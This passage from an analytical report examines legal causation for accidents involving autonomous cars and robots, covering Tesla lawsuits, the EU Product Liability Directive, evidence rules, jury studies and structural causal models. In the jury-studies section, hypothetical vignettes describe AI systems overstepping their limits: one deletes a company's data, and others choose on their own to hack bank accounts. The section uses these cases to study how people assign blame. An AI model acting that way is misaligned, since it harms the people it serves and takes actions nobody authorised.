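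A driver in New York who said that her Tesla's frozen touchscreen had made her crash lost her case because of the same requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026) reports that the accident report described the car hydroplaning before it hit the median. In January 2026, the judge dismissed the case, without having to find that the screen worked, because the driver had no expert evidence that it had malfunctioned or caused the crash. The court requires expert testimony for claims about complex vehicle software (Insurance Journal, 2026).

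The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes the claimant's task easier and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Cars already on the market by then stay under the previous rules, so most crashes won't fall under the new ones for years.

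The directive deals with missing evidence through disclosure orders and presumptions of defect. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

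The court presumes that a defect caused the harm if the claimant has established the defect and the harm is of a kind that typically results from it. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, the court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely. The New York driver might have got further under this rule, though she would still have needed some evidence that her touchscreen probably caused the crash.

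In the taxi example, once the passenger proves that the brake sensor was defective, a court could presume that the defect caused the rear-end collision, because failed automatic brakes typically lead to such crashes. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption, for example by showing that there was enough oil on the road to cause the crash even with working brakes. If the driver also failed to brake, the oil alone was enough to cause the crash, and so was the defect combined with the driver's failure. The defect then fails the but-for test, but it is still part of a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The directive does not define causation, so whether the rebuttal succeeds may depend on which test the national court uses.

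The objection is right that the victim needs a less detailed analysis under the new rules. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover everything from any one of them, and a careless driver's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured pedestrian. But the victim's own fault can reduce the award, and the company that pays may then want to recover money from its suppliers. Causal analysis will often matter more in that later dispute, between companies that can afford experts. It still matters for claims against people who did not make the product, such as drivers, fleet operators and employers.

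### Getting a causal analysis into evidence

US federal courts admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the testimony must show that it will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies a reliable method. Judges also often consider whether anyone has tested or published the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists accept it.

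An expert could probably defend the calculation in a formal causal analysis, since anyone can check a solver's result against the definition. The model is easier to challenge, because nobody has measured how often experts build wrong models of accidents, and different experts can give different equations for the same crash. No court appears to have ruled on a structural causal model of an accident.

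But courts do admit physical experiments that address counterfactual questions. Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested 2019 cars from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo to show that no manufacturer's system would have prevented McGee's crash. The judge admitted only the tests that were "substantially similar" to the crash.

| Test conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Daylight, 25 mph, approaching a target from behind in the same lane | Excluded |
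| Night, about 60 mph, approaching the side of a vehicle, with a human driver who swerves at the end | Admitted |
| Night, McGee's speed, the same model of SUV, and copies of the signs and flashing light | Admitted |

Driver assistance was switched off in all the test cars. Tesla said this was accurate because McGee had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator, while the plaintiffs said Autopilot was still on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that it could not exclude the tests over a disputed fact, and left the question to the jury. An expert's causal model would probably face the same kind of scrutiny. A judge might exclude a model that omits an important condition, but let the jury decide whether a variable was 0 or 1 that night.

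If a party offers a computer's conclusion without an expert, the hearsay rule gives little protection, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Judson and colleagues designed soid to make something like cross-examination possible. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafted the rule, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that public comments were mixed and that the committee did not recommend action. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

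The committee's revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result, and would require notice to the other side. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June 2026 and sent the rule back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says a small conference on the draft is planned for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

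The delay matters little for the methods in this report, because an expert must defend a causal model's equations, and Rule 702 already covers that expert. The revised draft also might not cover a causal solver. It replaced "machine-generated" evidence with the output of "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A solver that identifies the cause of a past crash does not clearly do any of these.

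### How jurors and other people assign fault to AI

A formal analysis is useful in an American jury trial only if it helps jurors, who have their own ideas about causes. Two recent sets of experiments tested how people judge harm involving AI. Neither used a car or robot, so they are only indirect evidence about cyber-physical systems.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as an AI system that deleted a company's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

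In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. When the AI was removed in the second round, some of that fault went to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 such judgments (73%), although all of it should go to the company if the company is answerable for its AI. One participant, who had assigned 15% to the AI, lowered the company's share from 40% to 30% and raised the victim's from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%.

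Some increase in every remaining share is expected, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared the second round with the first round's shares rescaled to total 100%. By that stricter measure, fault still shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

These shifts would be hard to justify with a formal model. Chockler and Halpern calculate the degree of responsibility separately for each factor, so the victim's degree would be the same in both rounds because the victim's conduct was the same. In Kacianka's approach, an AI cannot hold a commitment, so the investigator follows the arrows back to the people who influenced what it did. These may include the user, but they include the victim only if the victim also influenced the AI.

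People seem to rank parties' fault roughly by whether each party caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it, but these features do not determine the percentages they assign. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about all three features, which resemble the ingredients of Kacianka's definition of responsibility. In the second round, when two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more "yes" answers on obligation and ability received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% at random.

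In a third round, a live calculator showed participants how their fault percentages affected the compensation. Some learned rules with a cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover their full compensation from any company or user whose careless use of generative AI contributed to the harm. This would protect a victim when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

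In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied a simpler chain in which a person uses an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one of their studies, about 160 participants from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of the scenario and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
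|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

If the AI hacks only because of the user's request, a but-for model of the first two versions would make the user and the AI each a cause with degree of responsibility 1. The participants instead gave the higher rating to whoever had chosen to hack. In the first version, they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause, even though they judged the theft about equally likely without the user as without the AI. Their idea of a cause therefore includes more than whether the harm depended on the user or the AI.

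Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles and found that people rated a human as more causal than an AI that did the same thing. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. In a formal model, adding the developer earlier in the causal chain would not by itself make the user less of a cause. An expert who tells a jury that two parties were "equally causes" should therefore explain what that means, because jurors may take it as a claim about who chose to do wrong.

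### Why-Because Analysis for accident investigators

Accident investigators already have a method based on counterfactuals, called Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin's group at Bielefeld University developed in the 1990s, mainly for air accidents. The analyst works backwards from the accident, applying two tests at each step. The first is the but-for test, which checks whether each suggested factor was necessary for the event. The second checks whether the factors together were enough to produce it. If they were not, the analyst looks for what is missing. The result is a graph with an arrow from each factor to the event it helped produce.

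One of the group's early cases was an accident in Warsaw on September 14, 1993, in which a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an earth bank, killing two of the 70 people on board. The table gives a simplified version of the graph.

| Event | Factors |
|---|---|
| The aircraft hits the bank | It runs off the runway; the bank stands beyond the end |
| It runs off the runway | It lands far along the runway and fast; braking starts late |
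| Braking starts late | The software blocks the spoilers and reverse thrust until it registers a landing |
| The software registers the landing late | The left wheels touch down about nine seconds after the right; water keeps the wheels from spinning fast enough to give another signal |
| The left wheels touch down late | The crew tilt the aircraft for a crosswind, but the wind has changed |

The software worked as designed, blocking those controls because using them in the air would be extremely dangerous. The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, and also mentioned the aircraft's design and its manual. Their statement of causes left out the bank that the aircraft hit. In the graph by Ladkin's group, the bank is a necessary factor, because the collision could not have happened without it. This matters for prevention, since an airport can move a bank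 without waiting for better pilots or software.

A Why-Because graph suits investigators because it does not assign blame. Like Leveson's CAST, it can include decisions by organisations, such as the decision to build the bank. Unlike CAST, it requires the analyst to say whether each factor was necessary. This is still a judgment, and for organisational factors it can be as uncertain as it is for Uber's safety culture.

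The graph also translates easily into a causal model. If an event's factors were each necessary and together enough, its equation joins them with "and", for example

$$\text{HitBank} = \text{Overrun} \land \text{Bank}.$$

A graph of what happened leaves out backups that never came into play. Suzy's throw, for example, fails the first test unless the analyst describes the event more precisely, as the bottle breaking at that moment. An investigator who wants to know whether a proposed fix would have worked therefore has to add alternatives that played no part in the accident.

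### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA investigated Autopilot. The investigation is a good example of how a regulator uses counterfactuals, because most of the questions were about drivers in general rather than the cause of one crash.

NHTSA first had to determine whether attentive drivers would have avoided the crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, which suggests that many drivers could have braked or steered in time. Like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, that judgment required only sight lines, speeds and distances.

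A harder question was whether a different design would have kept more drivers attentive. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and strong control over the car encouraged people to trust it. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" and noted that other companies generally used more modest terms such as "assist". Regulators can use comparisons like these to support a general claim about a design. They do not need to know whether a particular driver would have watched the road in another car, which these comparisons do not establish.

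Tesla's remedy was a software update that added warnings and a way to suspend drivers who repeatedly misused the system. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes after the recall. That count alone doesn't show whether the update worked. The update halved the number of crashes if the same cars would have had 40 without it, but had no effect if they would have had 20. A regulator needs crash rates per mile for cars with and without the update, and has to account for anything else that changed at the same time.

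In the Benavides case, Cummings also used the recall as evidence about a single crash, saying that its remedy would "probably" have prevented the collision because McGee would probably have lost access to Autopilot before that day. His 23 strikeouts make the suspension plausible, but it is less certain that he would have ignored a dropped phone while driving without Autopilot.

Electrek reports that NHTSA has since upgraded its investigation of how Tesla's driving system performs in poor visibility to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. In this case, engineers can test much of the counterfactual directly by running the software on the same scene with clear camera images and checking whether it brakes.

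## How the choice of model changes the finding

Two experts can agree on the definition of a cause and on everything that happened, and still name different causes. Each has to decide which variables to include, which values they can take and what counts as normal, and any of these choices can change the answer.

### One accident, six models

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian. The robot gets commands from its maker's autopilot and from a remote operator, and a selector determines which commands reach the wheels. A dispatcher at the delivery company had switched the selector to the operator, who ordered the robot forward. The autopilot gave the same command, but that command had no effect because the selector was set to the operator.

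Let $R = 1$ if the operator orders the robot forward, $A = 1$ if the autopilot does, and $S = 1$ if the selector is on the operator rather than the autopilot. The robot hits the pedestrian ($H = 1$) according to

$$H = (S \land R) \lor (\neg S \land A).$$

On the day of the accident, the operator's order, the selector and the autopilot's order were all 1. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the operator's order is a cause of the accident, because the robot would have stopped without it. Moving the selector alone would not have prevented the accident, because the autopilot would have driven on. Changing the autopilot's order alone would not have prevented it either, because that order never reached the wheels. Changing both would have prevented it, so the selector and the autopilot's order together are a second cause, and each is part of a cause.

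The autopilot's maker will object that its software was not driving. Its expert can add two variables for whose order reached the wheels:

$$W_R = S \land R, \qquad W_A = \neg S \land A, \qquad H = W_R \lor W_A.$$

This model gives the same result as the basic one for every combination of orders and selector positions. But the expert can now freeze $W_A$ at its actual value of 0. Moving the selector alone then prevents the accident, so the selector setting is a cause on its own. The autopilot's order is superfluous, and AC3 removes it.

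The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised an abstract example with the same equation. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that a different pair of extra variables has the opposite effect. In terms of the robot, they would be

$$M_1 = R \land (A \lor S), \qquad M_2 = \neg R \land A \land \neg S, \qquad H = M_1 \lor M_2.$$

This looks contrived, but it also agrees with the basic model in every case and leaves the autopilot's order as part of a cause. Halpern used the 2005 definition, and the 2015 definition gives the same contrast.

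An engineer can sometimes settle which pair of variables is right, because adding a variable implies that someone could set it separately. If two cables run to the wheels, the engineer can cut the autopilot's cable, so $W_A$ describes something real, but if one line of code chooses between the orders, there may be no separate part to change. Halpern accepts that such variables may only help a modeller to structure the story.

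The finding also depends on which values a variable can take. Suppose the selector also has an "off" position, in which the robot stands still. A modeller might leave it out because nobody uses it during a delivery. If the model includes it, switching the robot off prevents the accident, and the autopilot's order again no longer counts as a cause.

Considering normality can reverse this result. An investigator who disregards scenarios less normal than what happened may exclude switching the robot off mid-delivery, which makes the autopilot's order part of a cause again. Now suppose the video lags so badly that operators usually drive on at this crossing. A scenario in which the operator stops is then less normal than what happened, so the same rule excludes it and the operator's order is not a cause, even though the robot would have stopped without that order.

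Finally, a modeller could treat the selector's position as exogenous. That rules it out as a cause, so only the operator remains.

| Model | Operator's order | Selector setting | Autopilot's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Adds whose order reached the wheels | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Adds an "off" position | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
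| Adds "off", but as abnormal during a delivery | Cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Basic model, but operators normally drive on | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Selector setting is exogenous | Cause | Excluded | Not a cause |

### Which norm counts?

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of norm, including what usually happens, what an institution's policy requires and how a part is supposed to function. These norms can conflict. If the company's handbook tells operators to stop for pedestrians but they usually drive on, they are following the statistical norm but breaking company policy. Whether the operator is a cause then depends on which norm the expert uses.

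The law sometimes determines the choice of model. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt was weaker than the legal standard, a court could treat it as a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances. For newer machines there may be no such standard, so people could choose norms that serve their own interests. Kacianka points out that if a model treats brake failure as normal, it will never count as the cause of an accident.

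### Can more detail settle the matter?

Halpern proved that the answer need not settle as a model becomes more detailed, even if every addition is conservative, meaning that the old variables behave as before.

In a variant of the bodyguard example, the bodyguard still uses the antidote, but nobody poisons the coffee. If the model includes a potential assassin who decided against it, the antidote counts as at least part of a cause of survival. If the modeller adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, it no longer counts. Adding a second potential assassin can make it count again, and further additions can keep reversing the finding indefinitely.

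Halpern also proved that a single event that was not a cause in the simpler model cannot become one in the more detailed model if it would have been abnormal for the added variables to behave differently from how they did. Both proofs use the 2005 definition. Halpern calls the assumption about abnormality strong but thinks it is often reasonable, because people tend not to notice things that behave as expected. It seems less safe after an accident, when the added variables may well describe things that went wrong.

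As a practical rule, Halpern and Hitchcock had earlier suggested that there is strong reason to accept a model once adding variables no longer changes the answer. If the answer keeps alternating, a lawyer can fairly attack an opponent for stopping at a point that suits their case.

### When each side brings its own model

In the robot case, the autopilot's maker would choose the model with the wheel variables. The operator would argue that driving on was normal, and the delivery company would treat its dispatcher's decision as background. Each party could hire an honest expert, run a solver and get a formally correct result.

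Halpern and Hitchcock suggest several grounds for attacking a model:

- It lacks a variable that would distinguish the rival causes. If two people shot at a victim, the model needs something like the side on which the bullet entered.
- A variable's range is too small. If the operator can only order "forward" or give no order, the model cannot represent an operator who orders a stop while the autopilot orders the robot forward.
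- The values of a variable do not exclude each other. A single variable for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's or Billy's, leaves out the possibility that both did or neither did.

The first of these favors the wheel variables over the basic robot model. None of them settles whether driving on was normal.

Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models*, apply the problem to the Tempe crash. They offer two simple equations for whether the car changes its trajectory:

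$$T = B \lor S \lor D \qquad \text{or} \qquad T = (B \land S) \lor D,$$

where $B$, $S$ and $D$ now stand for action by the emergency brake, the software and the driver. None of them acted. Under the first equation, any one of them could have changed the trajectory, so each failure is a cause. Under the second, only the driver could have done so alone, and the failures of the brake and the software are merely parts of a joint cause. Uber would obviously prefer the second.

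Evidence can decide between these two equations. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency brake alone usually avoided hitting Herzberg, which supports the first equation. An engineer can also test whether the driver is able to steer, so Poechhacker and Kacianka go too far in describing the three ways of connecting the driver to the car, discussed earlier, as equally valid simplifications. Halpern and Hitchcock give a better account, in which the modeller chooses the variables but the world then determines which equations are correct.

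### Three possible safeguards

The parties could agree on a model before deployment, when nobody knows whom it will favor. They would have to agree on ranges and norms as well as equations. They could do this during Kacianka's design-stage checks, though Kacianka has not tried these in practice. An accident may also reveal something the agreed model lacks. Allowing only conservative additions would not prevent manipulation, since the wheel variables are a conservative addition and adding them clears the autopilot's maker.

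Publishing the assumptions is easier, and Kacianka recommends discussion and ideally peer review of every causal model. Researchers have at least published their own equations, so readers can spot mistakes that a solver would not detect, such as those in the freeway model and the 2021 model of the Tempe crash.

An expert could also report only the findings that hold across all plausible models. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) comes close to testing this idea. Its method searches for small changes to a system's actions that would have changed the expected outcome under every causal model in a set assumed to contain the true one.

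In one test, the researchers took 100 recorded runs of a simulated system and calculated the lowest and highest scores a given policy could have achieved instead.

| What the method knows | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities estimated from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| Probabilities estimated from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

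More data narrows the gap, but a gap of 138 remains even with perfect statistics, because several causal models fit the same probabilities. The test used simulated data and did not involve a dispute about an accident.

The rule would produce no findings in the robot case, because no party's contribution appears in all six models. The operator is cleared in one, the selector setting is excluded from another, and the autopilot's order is left out of three. Any party could therefore block an unwelcome finding by adding one plausible model. An expert could more usefully state which assumption each finding depends on, for example that the operator's order was a cause unless driving on counts as normal. A court could then decide whether that assumption holds.

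In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) builds this uncertainty into the definition of an actual cause. In this account, a claim about an actual cause serves as a test of whether the models people consider plausible include the true one. *Robot Pouring* (2025), which analyses why a robot spilled what it was pouring, warns that its findings depend on a careful choice of variables, a correct graph and good probability estimates.

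### Who gets to write the model?

Poechhacker and Kacianka argue that a causal model is itself a social product. They draw on American pragmatism, a tradition that judges ideas by how well they solve practical problems. The pragmatist John Dewey held that people link events as cause and effect to solve a problem, and that any such link simplifies an endless chain. In the Tempe crash, the chain could begin with the engineers who built the car or with the driver who started it, and it continues past the impact to internal bleeding and lack of oxygen. Someone decides where the chain begins and ends, so one should ask whose problem the model solves.

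They conclude that a model must be understandable and acceptable to the people it affects, who must also be able to reject it. This is a good standard for variables and norms but a poor one for equations, because a community can accept a false equation. For example, many people might accept a model that blames only the safety driver.

A related criticism is that power is more than causal influence. Kacianka measures an actor's power by the range of values the actor's variable can take. By this measure, a safety driver who may refuse to work alone has the power to refuse, even if she would lose her job for it. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power also includes keeping questions off the agenda and shaping what people take for granted. A company that writes the causal model has both kinds of power, since it can leave out its staffing decisions and describe its habits as normal.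 A modeller can add a variable for the staffing decisions, but the model still doesn't represent the power to choose its variables.

Expert testimony involves the same modelling choices and often leaves them unstated, which is the best reply to the objection that the finding depends on the model. An expert who says that "the operator caused the accident" has also assumed something about the selector and about normal driving. A written model states those assumptions as equations that others can challenge. Data can refute some models, although it cannot prove one correct.

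This advantage is limited. The basic robot model omits an "off" position, but only someone who knows the machine will notice. Kacianka also worries that presenting a single model hides ambiguity, and finds it easier to agree on a graph than on the details of its equations.

### No accepted measure of similarity or quality

A court with two models might want to know how much they differ. *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) offers a yes-or-no test of equivalence for models with different variables. Roughly, two models are equivalent if they agree on which shared variables can influence which others, and on which values are sufficient for which others. Collapsing a simple chain of variables into one step, as described earlier, preserves equivalence, but replacing $C = A$ with $C = \neg A$ does not, even though the graph stays the same.

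In 2022, Kacianka wrote that there was no way to measure how similar two causal models are or to rank them by quality. Researchers have since proposed several measures of similarity:

- *SCMD* (2025) compares how two models respond to interventions, for every pair of a changed variable and an affected one.
- *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) compares graphs through the models they represent. It finds that the structural Hamming distance, which counts differences between the arrows, tends to overestimate how far apart graphs are.
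- *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (2025) sets criteria for choosing among the many existing measures, since causal graphs often differ in size and have no one-to-one match between variables.

None of these has become an accepted standard, and a small distance would not guarantee the same finding. The basic robot model and the one with the wheel variables respond identically to every intervention on the variables they share, so a measure based on those responses would put the distance between them at zero, even though they lead to different findings about the autopilot. Similarity is also not a measure of quality, since two similar models can both be wrong.

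### From predicting accidents to explaining one

Kacianka assumes that a good model for design also explains past events well. This held in all the examples examined in the thesis, but Kacianka does not prove it and accepts that it may be true only of some kinds of model.

The robot shows that it cannot be true in general. Suppose that, when a pedestrian is in the way, the selector is on the operator 10% of the time, the operator wrongly orders the robot forward once in 100 cases, and the autopilot does so once in 1,000. If these are independent, the probability of a collision is

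$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0019.$$

The basic model and the one with the wheel variables both give this figure. A designer could not learn from crash statistics that the basic model lacked anything, but after an accident, whether the autopilot's order counts as part of a cause depends on the missing variables. A designer who wants the model to serve both purposes should follow Halpern's advice and include variables for the mechanism, particularly where more than one mechanism could produce the harm.

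### Questions from Dagstuhl

Könighofer and colleagues report that participants ended the 2023 seminar by writing open questions on cards, several of which concern the choice of model. Participants asked how society can document and scrutinise models of people and machines together, and who decides the rules for accountability. They also asked how to organise validation, which checks whether a model fits the world, as opposed to verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification. Another question was how to manage drift when specifications and the structure of a model stay fixed. Drift affects any model agreed before deployment, because the machine's software and surroundings will change.

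One participant asked how well the counterfactuals generated by machine learning match those people use to decide who was responsible. The same question applies to formal causal models. To clear the autopilot, the robot's model must include a case in which the selector is on the autopilot, the autopilot orders the robot forward, and the wheels do not move, a scenario few jurors would think to ask about.
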